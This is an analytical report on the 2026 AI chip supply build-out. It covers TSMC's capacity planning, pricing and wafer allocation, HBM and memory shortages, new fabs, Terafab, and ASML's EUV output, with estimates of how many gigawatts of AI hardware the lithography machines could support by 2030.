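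TSMC has not published a budget for 2027. According to 张, analysts expected $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

### Why customers' forecasts don't add up

To estimate demand, TSMC collects product plans from chip design companies, which now start working with it two to three years before production, and separately judges how big the whole market could become. It also talks to its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies. By January, some of these had begun asking TSMC directly for capacity.

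TSMC then discounts the total demand its customers report. On its July call, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to judge the total itself.

Honest forecasts can add up to more chips than customers will buy. Suppose cloud companies will buy 10 million accelerators in 2028, and three chip designers expect to sell them 7 million, 3 million and 2 million. A foundry that builds enough capacity for all 12 million will leave a sixth of it idle. The same demand can also appear twice if an AI lab discusses one project with both Nvidia and Google and each includes it in its plans.

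Deposits discourage padded orders, but a buyer who is sincerely too optimistic will willingly pay one. Wei did not say how large a discount TSMC applies, and he admitted that its judgement "might not be correct".

TSMC also checks whether data centres will be ready to run its chips. In January Wei said the company had looked at supplies of electricity, turbines, racks and cooling systems. By July it was following the progress of individual data centres so that its chips would not end up in inventory, and in October he said TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. These checks should detect the kind of stockpile that hid falling demand in 2022, but they can't show whether people will pay enough for AI to keep a finished data centre busy.

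TSMC does not seem to plan in units of AI compute. In January Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many tokens and how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's forecast would support. Wei replied that chips improved so much with each generation that he had lost track. He was more interested in how much money TSMC could make from a gigawatt.

TSMC forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly nine- to tenfold in total. Six months later, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update. Wei declined to give a number because it kept increasing.

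### More wafers from existing fabs

Since new fabs could not add output before 2027, TSMC tried to get more out of those it had. It converted 5nm tools to make 3nm chips, which is possible because the two nodes use many of the same machines. TSMC gains less than one 3nm wafer for each 5nm wafer it gives up, because a 3nm wafer needs more processing steps. It also moved work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and an older line with free machines can do some of the steps that don't need the newest equipment. Engineers also raised the output of individual tools. In April, TSMC said it would close two old fabs that used smaller wafers and reuse the space for leading-edge work.

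| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | High-performance computing | Smartphones | 3nm share of wafer revenue | 5nm share of wafer revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 55% | 32% | 28% | 35% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 61% | 26% | 25% | 36% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 66% | 22% | 30% | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 68% | 21% | 33% | 28% |

TSMC's 3nm sales grew by about 70 percent between the first and third quarters, assuming wafers made up a steady share of its revenue. None of the newly announced 3nm fabs had opened by then. Revenue from 5nm stayed roughly flat. Prices and machines installed earlier must account for some of the 3nm growth, but it still suggests that a foundry under pressure can raise output substantially without a new building.

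TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, because customers move on to the next one. In April it made an exception for 3nm, announcing new capacity in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added another 3nm fab in Tainan to its plans, with production due to start in the first half of 2028, when the node will be more than five years old. Sunny Lin of UBS pointed out in January that TSMC's nodes used to earn the most in their second or third year and now do so in their fourth or fifth, which makes building a fab late in a node's life less risky than it used to be.

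TSMC still had to decide who got the wafers. In April it said that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." In July Wei described a more active role, in which TSMC and its customers allocated wafers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips. AI agents had increased demand for CPUs, the ordinary processors that run the software around a model. Dylan Patel's account that TSMC preferred making Amazon's CPU to making Amazon's AI accelerator also fits poorly with the April statement.

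Revenue figures show that AI companies received nearly all the extra output, while phone makers kept most of their existing supply. Sales for high-performance computing rose from about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphone sales slipped from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. The figures don't show which customers were refused.

### Arizona, Texas and public money

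In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the money would pay for "four or more" additional fabs, counting packaging plants. When two analysts asked for a schedule, he told both that it would depend on the market. So the $100 billion is a statement of intent, and TSMC can slow the spending if orders weaken.

TSMC's biggest AI customers are American and want some of their chips made in the United States. The US government wants this too. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants in 2024, and in 2025 Congress raised a tax credit for chip factories to 35 percent, provided construction starts before the end of 2026. The government has also threatened tariffs. In a trade deal reached in January 2026, Taiwan obtained lower tariffs, partly in return for $250 billion of investment by its companies. TSMC's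 July announcement, which was large and had a loose timetable, is useful in such negotiations regardless of how much the company eventually builds.

Making chips costs more in Arizona than in Taiwan. TSMC expects new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Wei said in January that defect rates in Arizona were almost equal to Taiwan's, so quality no longer seems to be the problem. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona. Most of the rest will stay in Taiwan, partly because engineers ramping up a new node need to be near the researchers who developed it. TSMC plans 13 chipmaking and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

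TSMC may expand in Texas next. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's application for local tax breaks on a campus in Brazos County. In the filing, TSMC budgets $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of it in 2030. The application doesn't oblige TSMC to build anything, but the dates show how long its planners expect a new site to take.

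### Two ways to price a shortage

With demand so far above supply, TSMC could have charged much more. Huang said in January that its pricing would be "strategic, not opportunistic", and that price increases in recent years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that the average price of a TSMC wafer had risen about 20 percent a year for two years. Much of that rise came from customers moving to newer, more expensive nodes, so his estimate does not necessarily contradict Huang's account.

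In July Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin and would be happy with 68 percent. TSMC's gross margin that quarter was 67.7 percent, so it was still very profitable despite its restraint on prices.

Whether a customer could survive such a price rise depends on what it makes. For Nvidia's H100, quadrupling the wafer price would have taken less than 5 percent of the sales from each wafer. But suppose a 3nm wafer costs $20,000 and yields 500 phone processors, so each costs $40. At four times the wafer price, each processor costs $160, and the phone maker has to find another $120 per phone. TSMC could charge AI companies more than phone companies for the same wafer, but it would then be exploiting the customers it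 hopes to keep for the next ten years.

TSMC's customers design each chip around its process, which ties them to TSMC for years. A customer that felt cheated couldn't leave quickly, but it could start paying Intel or Samsung to become a real alternative. Ordinary memory chips, by contrast, follow industry standards, so buyers can switch makers and generally choose the cheapest. During a glut they will push prices below cost, as they did in 2023, even if the maker treated them well during the last shortage. A memory maker therefore has little to gain from restraining its prices in a shortage.

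In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 percent in a single quarter.

The two policies also distribute chips differently. TSMC keeps its prices below what buyers would pay, so it has to ration chips, and it decides who gets less than they want by judging each customer. Memory makers rely more on price to allocate supply, so the buyers with the thinnest margins drop out.

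### Why AI memory uses so much wafer area

Micron has told investors that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM made on the same process, and that the ratio will be higher for newer generations. Part of the reason is that an HBM chip exchanges data over a thousand or more parallel connections, and vertical wires through the silicon link it to the chips above and below. These wires and the circuits that drive them take up space that would otherwise store data.

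The rest is lost in stacking. If a manufacturer bonds 12 layers and each layer bonds successfully 98 percent of the time, 22 percent of the stacks fail (1 − 0.98¹²), even though most of the chips in them were good. For example, if an HBM chip is 1.8 times as large as an ordinary chip with the same capacity, and its yield after stacking is 60 percent of the ordinary chip's, each usable bit takes three times the area (1.8 / 0.6).

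So every wafer that moves to HBM shrinks the total supply of memory. If the industry switches 20 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it gets only as many bits of HBM as would fit on about seven ordinary wafers. Data centres also need ordinary memory for their CPUs, so AI raised demand for ordinary memory while its purchases of HBM reduced the supply.

Computer makers can't ship a laptop without memory and can only reduce the amount so far, so they bid up the price sharply when supply falls even modestly short. The higher price changed which product memory makers preferred to sell. If, for example, a wafer can hold either three units of ordinary memory at $3 each or one unit of HBM at $15, the HBM wafer brings in $15 and the ordinary wafer $9. Once ordinary memory passes $5 a unit, the ordinary wafer brings in more, and at $10 it brings in twice as much. Because HBM also costs more to process,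 ordinary memory becomes the more profitable product before its price reaches $5.

Makers sell much of their HBM under yearly agreements, while ordinary memory prices change at least every quarter. During the shortage, ordinary memory became as profitable as HBM. From then on, an AI company that wanted more HBM had to outbid both its rivals and the buyers of memory for phones, laptops and servers. It usually could, because companies were still earning enough from accelerators to pay more for HBM, even though HBM was already the largest part of an accelerator's component cost.

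Phone and PC makers were in a worse position. In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13 percent that year, and Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by about 10 percent. Cheap phones were affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their buyers are the least willing to pay extra. Micron had already decided in December 2025 to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, so that it could supply larger customers.

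Wei said in January that he expected hardly any growth in phone and PC units, but that TSMC's customers mostly sold expensive models and had not changed their plans. By July he was calling price-sensitive markets "challenged", and he repeated the warning in October. Weak phone sales probably freed few advanced logic wafers for AI, because the cheapest phones mostly use older nodes.

### New memory fabs

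All three makers responded with new fabs. The dates below are those they had announced by early 2026.

| Company | Site | Expected first output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First fab at Yongin, South Korea | 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron | First new fab in Boise, Idaho | mid-2027 |
| Micron | Existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, bought from Powerchip | second half of 2027 |
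| Micron | Second new fab in Boise | end of 2028 |
| Micron | First fab near Syracuse, New York | around 2030 |

SK Hynix brought forward the opening of its Yongin fab by three months, to February 2027. Samsung had paused work on its P5 fab during the last downturn and restarted it in November 2025. Micron raised its capital budget for the fiscal year ending in August 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion and then to more than $25 billion. In December 2025 the company said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted.

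Buying an existing building, as Micron did in Taiwan, saves the time it takes to build a clean room, the dust-free hall where the machines stand. The owner still has to install the machines and get the process working, which Micron expected to take more than a year. Memory makers that had stopped building in 2023 had few empty clean rooms to fill when prices rose, so they could not make many more chips in 2026, even with very high profits.

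### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

A long shortage gives customers a reason to look for another foundry. Intel and Samsung, the only real candidates, both had new support. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, and the following month Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company. Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla at its fab in Taylor, Texas, and had large profits from memory chips to spend.

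Wei argued that money could not close the gap quickly. He said on TSMC's July call that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". In January he had estimated that a designer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and another one to two to bring the product into volume production. Every foundry has its own design rules, so a company that switches has to redo much of the layout, make test chips and wait for results.

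He has an interest in telling customers and shareholders that switching is slow. But his estimate implies that a designer who started working with Intel in 2025 could have chips in volume by 2028 to 2030, when TSMC's own expansion is supposed to pay off. Even if there is "no shortcut," the time needed to switch protects TSMC for the next few years but not necessarily after that.

Wei was more relaxed about packaging. Intel's EMIB-T technology can join logic and memory dies made elsewhere, and analysts asked whether it threatened TSMC's CoWoS. Wei welcomed it, saying that TSMC's packaging lines were so full that they limited its customers' growth, and that TSMC could sell more wafers if Intel packaged some of the chips. He rejected the suggestion that a rival could use packaging as a way into making the wafers.

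Musk is planning a newcomer, Terafab, through SpaceX and Tesla. Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* that the first phase, in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, would cost more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined in April and is to contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. According to a SpaceX filing, though, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate individual projects, timelines and spending.

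In the spring Wei had answered a question about Terafab with his estimate of how long a fab takes. By October TSMC was in talks to use some of Terafab's capacity. The two sides disagreed publicly about who would run the fab. Musk wrote on X that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it, while Wei said TSMC had to run any fab it was involved in. A foundry's know-how is largely in how it operates its machines, so TSMC would be reluctant to let another company learn it, especially one working with Intel.

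Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, passed on a report in November from the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that Musk might let TSMC build and operate the plant after all. This account is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is right, a project that began as a way around the shortage at TSMC would become another TSMC fab, possibly with someone else sharing the cost. TSMC has also proposed a campus nearby, in Brazos County.

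### Still too little, or soon too much

Events since January are consistent with Stratechery's view that only competition would make TSMC invest more, but don't prove it. In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether rivals' plans affected how much TSMC built, and Wei said they "definitely" did. By October, Wei was saying that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. But customers' requests also rose over those months, which would have pushed the budget up even without competition.

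TSMC's own numbers are good evidence that it is still building too little. It began the year expecting sales to grow by almost 30 percent and ended up expecting 44 percent. It raised that forecast in October without raising its budget, while adding to its already enormous cash holdings. When Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested in July that demand for the most advanced chips might be 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, Wei wouldn't give a figure but called it "a very big gap." 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that in October Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, since customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded. With a gross margin of two-thirds, TSMC also loses more on each missed sale than in 2023, so it should be willing to risk more idle capacity now.

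Expansion depends on the supply of chipmaking tools as well as on cash. The tools were in short supply by October, and a larger budget can't buy tools that haven't been built. TSMC said it had planned ahead with its suppliers and expected no bottleneck in its own expansion. If that is right, TSMC could have chosen a larger expansion by planning for it earlier.

The argument for caution is about the end of the decade. Wei told Hariharan that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then. In the spring, TSMC planned to increase its 2nm capacity by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it, and by July it had raised the plan further. The new memory fabs open in the same period, and Intel and Samsung might add capacity then too. A similar overlap of new fabs led to the memory bust of 1996.

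Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said in July that TSMC's five largest customers seemed to account for more of its sales than ever, and that some were financing the companies that bought their products. Nvidia and Amazon, for example, supplied most of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026, and OpenAI spends heavily on both companies' chips or cloud services. Some of the demand for TSMC's chips is therefore paid for with its customers' own money. Wei was not worried about concentration, because many new companies were entering the AI market, and he said TSMC did not finance customers itself. But those new companies may depend on the same investors, and his checks on the cloud companies' wealth provide little evidence about the new companies' finances.

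The evidence for 2026 and 2027 favours the critics. TSMC sold everything it could make on its advanced nodes and could have sold much more. Nobody has comparable evidence for 2029, and TSMC doesn't have to decide yet. In its Texas filing, tools and equipment make up more than 60 percent of the cost, and most of that spending comes only a year before production starts. TSMC can therefore put up the building and see how demand develops before committing most of the money, provided it can still get the machines when it wants them.

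## 2026 to 2030: How many lithography machines the AI build-out needs

ASML's EUV machine is the hardest to replace of all the machines a new fab needs. In March 2026 Patel predicted that by 2028 or 2029 ASML's output would limit AI compute more than anything else. He also estimated how much AI hardware each machine can support, so readers can check his prediction against what ASML has announced since.

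### How an EUV machine works

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines used for advanced chips work with light of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which is much harder to produce. Inside an EUV machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. The first laser pulses spread each droplet into a shape that absorbs energy well, and the last and strongest pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

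Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent is left (0.7¹⁰). One of these reflections is off the mask, and the mirrors after it shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size.

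The machine exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that sweep in opposite directions during the exposure. The wafer then shifts to the next rectangle, and the process repeats dozens of times to cover the whole wafer. Patel says the stages' acceleration is about nine times that of gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so the individual parts must move with an error of less than one nanometre.

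### Why ASML's suppliers expand slowly

Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer in several planes. Engineers then rebuild and retest it in the fab, which takes many months.

The mirrors are the hardest part to make faster. They come from Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML bought a 24.9 percent stake in 2016. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, so 65 machines a year need roughly 1,200 mirrors, which is too few for mass production. A small error in a mirror's curve or coating can spoil everything the machine prints. Patel calls the work "quite artisanal", and new staff can't learn it quickly.

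ASML acknowledged in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits its own output (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss has been expanding in Germany to relieve the constraint (Li, 2026, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*). But the first new building at its Oberkochen site opened in 2026, four years after Zeiss broke ground there. At that pace, a building begun now would open around 2030. Patel thinks the suppliers could have started sooner if they had expected more demand from AI.

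### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

AI companies usually state their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power, so Patel worked out how many EUV passes it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt. A pass is one trip of a wafer through the machine to print one layer. A 3nm wafer needs about 70 layers of lithography, of which 20 use EUV.

| Wafers for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
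| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5nm logic | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.8 million |
| All | | | 2 million |

Patel gave the wafer numbers, the 20 passes and the total. The passes for 5nm and DRAM are rough values chosen to match that total. Memory makers differ a good deal in their use of EUV, and Micron adopted it years after its Korean rivals.

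Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

Two million passes therefore take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML would add 70 that year, 80 the next and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman's goal for OpenAI, a gigawatt a week by 2030, would take about a quarter of that.

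The three and a half lithography machines needed for a gigawatt of AI data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Buyers would presumably pay far more for extra machines if ASML could make them. Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than it has improved the machines.

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour seems a reasonable average for the existing machines, although he did not explain it and ASML rates its NXE:3800E model at 220. That rating assumes a fairly small dose of light, 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The finest layers often need twice as much, because too little light leaves the edges of the lines ragged. At the rated speed a wafer takes about 16 seconds. If 10 of those are exposure and the rest is movement, doubling the dose adds 10 seconds and cuts output to about 136 wafers an hour. Many machines in use are also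 older and slower, and all of them lose time to test wafers, mask changes and waiting for other tools.

### Which assumptions matter

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a 10 percent change in the number of machines or in their speed changes the answer by 10 percent. The assumptions that could be furthest off therefore matter most. Each row of the table changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the others.

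| Change | Ceiling in 2030 (gigawatts a year) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 200 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 270 |
| 40,000 3nm wafers per gigawatt instead of 55,000 | 240 |
| Machines run 80 percent of the time | 180 |
| Machines delivered in 2030 start work too late to count | 170 |
| AI gets 60 percent of EUV passes | 120 |

The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt may be too high. If each wafer yields 45 large working dies, as with Nvidia's H100, 55,000 wafers yield about 2.5 million dies. A gigawatt would then supply only about 400 watts per die, including cooling and networking, whereas an H100 alone can draw 700 watts and newer chips draw more. Some of the wafers go into CPUs, switches and network chips, which Patel says are also moving to 3nm, and Rubin may yield fewer working dies per wafer. Even so, the figure looks high, and a lower one would raise the ceiling.

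AI's share of the machines is the largest uncertainty. Patel estimated that about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity would start up in America in 2026. At 3.5 machines a gigawatt, making the chips for these data centres would occupy about 70 machines, a quarter of those in use. Their true share was probably lower, because most of their chips were made on 5nm-class processes, which have fewer EUV layers. Data centres elsewhere add to AI's total. Still, Patel's figures imply that most EUV passes in 2026 went to something other than new American data centres, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up.

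Compute can also keep growing under a ceiling in gigawatts. If chips in 2030 do three times as many operations per watt as Rubin, 200 gigawatts of them will provide three times the compute of 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

### ASML's faster plan

Four months after Patel's interview, ASML (2026) told investors that it could make about 65 low-NA EUV machines that year, planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. Low-NA machines are the standard kind, and few chipmakers yet use the newer High-NA machines, which collect a wider cone of light and print finer lines. These increases would mean about 85 low-NA machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, or 104 in 2028 if ASML meant 30 percent of the 2026 figure both times. Patel had expected 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even with "very aggressive" expansion.

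ASML attributed the decision to very strong orders and to commitments from customers that were speeding up their own expansion. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said customers had booked nearly all its EUV capacity through 2027, including the increase (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). Chief financial officer Roger Dassen said the plan allowed for Musk's Terafab. The announcement suited ASML, since some investors had doubted it could grow, and its shares rose nearly 4 percent. But booked orders are much better evidence of demand than forecasts. ASML also had the cash to expand, since it spent €1.1 billion buying back its own shares that quarter.

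By October even this plan was too small. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet as saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers." ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 30 percent increase for 2028, and in September it had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, but Nordqvist points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) that interest in a future order is not a sale, and that customers can change their forecasts before ASML delivers. ASML's sales were already rising, from €8.8 billion in the first quarter to €11.7 billion in the third, and it expected €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth.

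The next table recalculates Patel's ceiling using ASML's plan. It starts from 275 existing machines and keeps his 3.5 machines per gigawatt. The last column assumes that machines delivered in 2026 or later process 100 wafers an hour and older ones process 75. This increase of a third is slightly smaller than the percentage increase in ASML's ratings from the previous model to the NXE:3800E.

| Deliveries after 2028 | Machines in 2030 | Ceiling, all at 75 an hour | Ceiling, new machines at 100 |
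| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at 110 a year | 755 | 220 GW | 260 GW |
| Grow 30 percent a year | 865 | 250 GW | 300 GW |

Reaching 110 machines two years early adds only about 10 percent to Patel's ceiling, because EUV machines last many years and most of those in use in 2030 would exist under either plan. Faster machines add more, and upgrading the machines chipmakers already own may be the quickest way to print more wafers. ASML's service and upgrade sales grew from €2.5 billion in the first quarter to €3.3 billion in the third. Patel says the light source is going from 500 watts to 1,000. In the earlier example, doubling the source's power would cancel out the doubled dose and bring the machine back to 220 wafers an hour, without new mirrors from Zeiss.

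Other improvements will come too late for the 2026 to 2030 build-out. A High-NA machine exposes only half the usual area at a time, which is a drawback for the very large dies in AI chips. ASML plans to fix this with larger masks, which it promises will raise productivity by 40 percent, but TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the target date at 2033.

A more cautious calculation uses the faster new machines and 110 deliveries a year after 2028, ignores machines delivered in 2030 and gives AI 60 percent of the passes. It yields about 130 gigawatts a year, which is 6.5 times Patel's 20 gigawatts for 2026, or growth of 60 percent a year. That is more than enough for Altman's 52 gigawatts. But Patel also counts Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year in space and guesses that Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, which brings the total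 to more than 250. So ASML's output could well be too small to meet all of these companies' goals by 2030, as Patel argued, but it would still allow AI hardware to grow severalfold.

### The shortage of other tools

In July, TSMC forecast an expansion without bottlenecks. That forecast looked doubtful by early December, when C.C. Wei broke ground on the company's fifth fab in Arizona and told customers he had no more wafers to share. According to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026), he said TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers "because they did not give us enough tools." He pointed out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and advised customers to press them instead of TSMC.

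Wei was joking, and the joke was convenient for a foundry whose customers had complained about its supply for a year. A toolmaker could have replied that TSMC cut its own spending in 2023 and 2024. But Wei then said more seriously that deliveries were still falling short, and Fouquet had conceded much the same about ASML in October. The July statement may have been true of the expansion TSMC was planning at the time, but customers had since kept raising their forecasts, and a toolmaker that could supply the old plan might not be able to supply a larger one.

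Patel had expected chipmaking equipment to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, so the shortage came early, and it was broader than he had predicted. Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and a fab that has its EUV machines but lacks etching tools can't finish more wafers. In September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) had already listed equipment shortages among the problems that could slow expansion. ASML was trying to shorten the time it takes to assemble a machine.

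### Going back to older nodes

If EUV machines are scarce, chipmakers could return to processes that don't need them. TSMC began making 7nm chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone. A DUV machine can't print the closely spaced lines of these chips in one exposure, so the fab builds up a layer from several interleaved patterns, a method called multi-patterning.

The host of Patel's podcast suggested reviving these lines for AI. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip, does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also apply to 7nm chips. The host thought older fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

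Patel replied that this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but that counting operations understates the loss. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has spread one model over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let more of the work stay inside one chip. As evidence, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two Chinese models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips when each user gets 100 tokens a second.

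That comparison doesn't support Patel's point very well. Hopper and Blackwell belong to the same process generation, as he says himself, so smaller transistors can't explain a twentyfold gain. Most of the gain must have come from networking, memory and packaging, and a new 7nm chip could use some of the same improvements.

The stronger objections to 7nm chips are that they need more wafer area and more electricity for the same work. TSMC's advertised improvements imply that a 3nm wafer holds nearly three times as much logic as a 7nm one, and that 3nm chips use about half the power for the same work. A gigawatt of 7nm chips would therefore do half the work of a gigawatt of Rubin and need about 80,000 wafers instead of 55,000. The host guessed that the industry could make around 150,000 7nm wafers a month. If all of them went to AI, they would supply about 22 gigawatts a year, equivalent in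 computing power to 11 gigawatts of Rubin. That would help in a severe shortage, but it is a small addition to a ceiling of 200 gigawatts. The accelerators would still need HBM, and much of the newest memory also uses EUV.

Larger packages can recover some of the speed that older chips lose in communication. Nvidia plans to go from two large dies in Blackwell to four in Rubin Ultra. Tesla's Dojo put 25 dies on a unit the size of a wafer, though it had no room for HBM and suited image-recognition networks better than language models. A package with four dies still uses four dies' worth of wafer, so larger packages don't reduce the number of EUV passes. Patel adds that almost any packaging method that works with 7nm dies will also work with 3nm ones.

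### China without EUV

Chinese chipmakers already have to work this way. US-led export controls bar ASML from selling them EUV machines or its best DUV machines. ASML can still sell them less capable DUV machines, and China accounts for about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or around €9 billion. As Sterling and Vifflin note, that is a smaller share than in recent years but a larger amount, and American lawmakers have proposed tighter limits. According to Patel, all of China's 7nm and 14nm production depends on ASML's DUV machines.

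With enough multi-patterning, DUV machines can print features well below 7nm. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to get below 3nm without EUV, according to DIGITIMES. Doing this cheaply and reliably is difficult. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers, and each patterning step ruins 1 percent of chips. With one step per layer, 82 percent of the chips work (0.99²⁰). With four steps per layer, only 45 percent do (0.99⁸⁰), and those layers take four times as much machine time. Chinese designers have partly made up for their disadvantage with packaging. Huawei, for example, put two dies in one of its Ascend accelerators.

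China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make them in quantity. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. Patel is more confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030. His guess, which he calls "a shot in the dark", is about 100 a year, compared with the hundreds ASML makes now.

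Chinese production will therefore do little to raise the limit for American AI companies before 2030, especially since Chinese buyers are short of advanced chips themselves. But Patel thinks China could eventually make more chips than the United States and its allies if AI takes longer to pay off than American companies expect, because China would by then have its own supply chain for the whole process.

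## How people in chipmaking see their part in AI progress

In July 2026, C.C. Wei and Wendell Huang told investors that TSMC was spending a record sum because of its customers. They used the phrase "support our customers' growth", or nearly the same words, three times in their prepared remarks. Wei also welcomed the new demand for CPUs to run AI agents. He said it didn't matter to TSMC which of the competing CPU designs won, because almost all of the designers were its customers.

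This attitude is traditional for a foundry. TSMC has promised since 1987 not to compete with the companies whose chips it makes, and a foundry with strong opinions about what AI should be for would worry some of them. Analysts on investor calls also encourage this sort of talk by asking about margins and budgets. The calls are therefore better evidence of how TSMC wants shareholders to see it than of what its leaders think AI is for.

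### Liu and Wong ask for more credit

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and H.-S. Philip Wong, its chief scientist and a professor at Stanford, argued in March 2024 that chipmaking deserves more credit for AI progress. Their article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (Liu and Wong, 2024), attributed modern AI to better algorithms, huge amounts of training data and more energy-efficient computing. They credited the last of these to semiconductor technology and wrote that it "has received less than its fair share of credit, despite its ubiquity."

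According to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, Liu and Wong's main historical claim is that the leading-edge chips of the time made each major AI milestone possible. That is a little too strong. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in 2012 on 40nm gaming cards, when Nvidia was already selling 28nm ones. Google's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using Google's first TPU, a 28nm chip, when phones already had 14nm and 16nm chips. In both cases researchers used chips about one node behind the best available. Liu and Wong are still right that the same work would have been hopeless on the chips of ten years earlier.

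People in chipmaking tend to see their own contribution most clearly. Bill Dally, whose company designs chips, attributed only a factor of 2.5 in a thousandfold gain to better manufacturing. Liu and Wong, whose company manufactures chips, attributed the whole gain in efficient computing to semiconductor technology.

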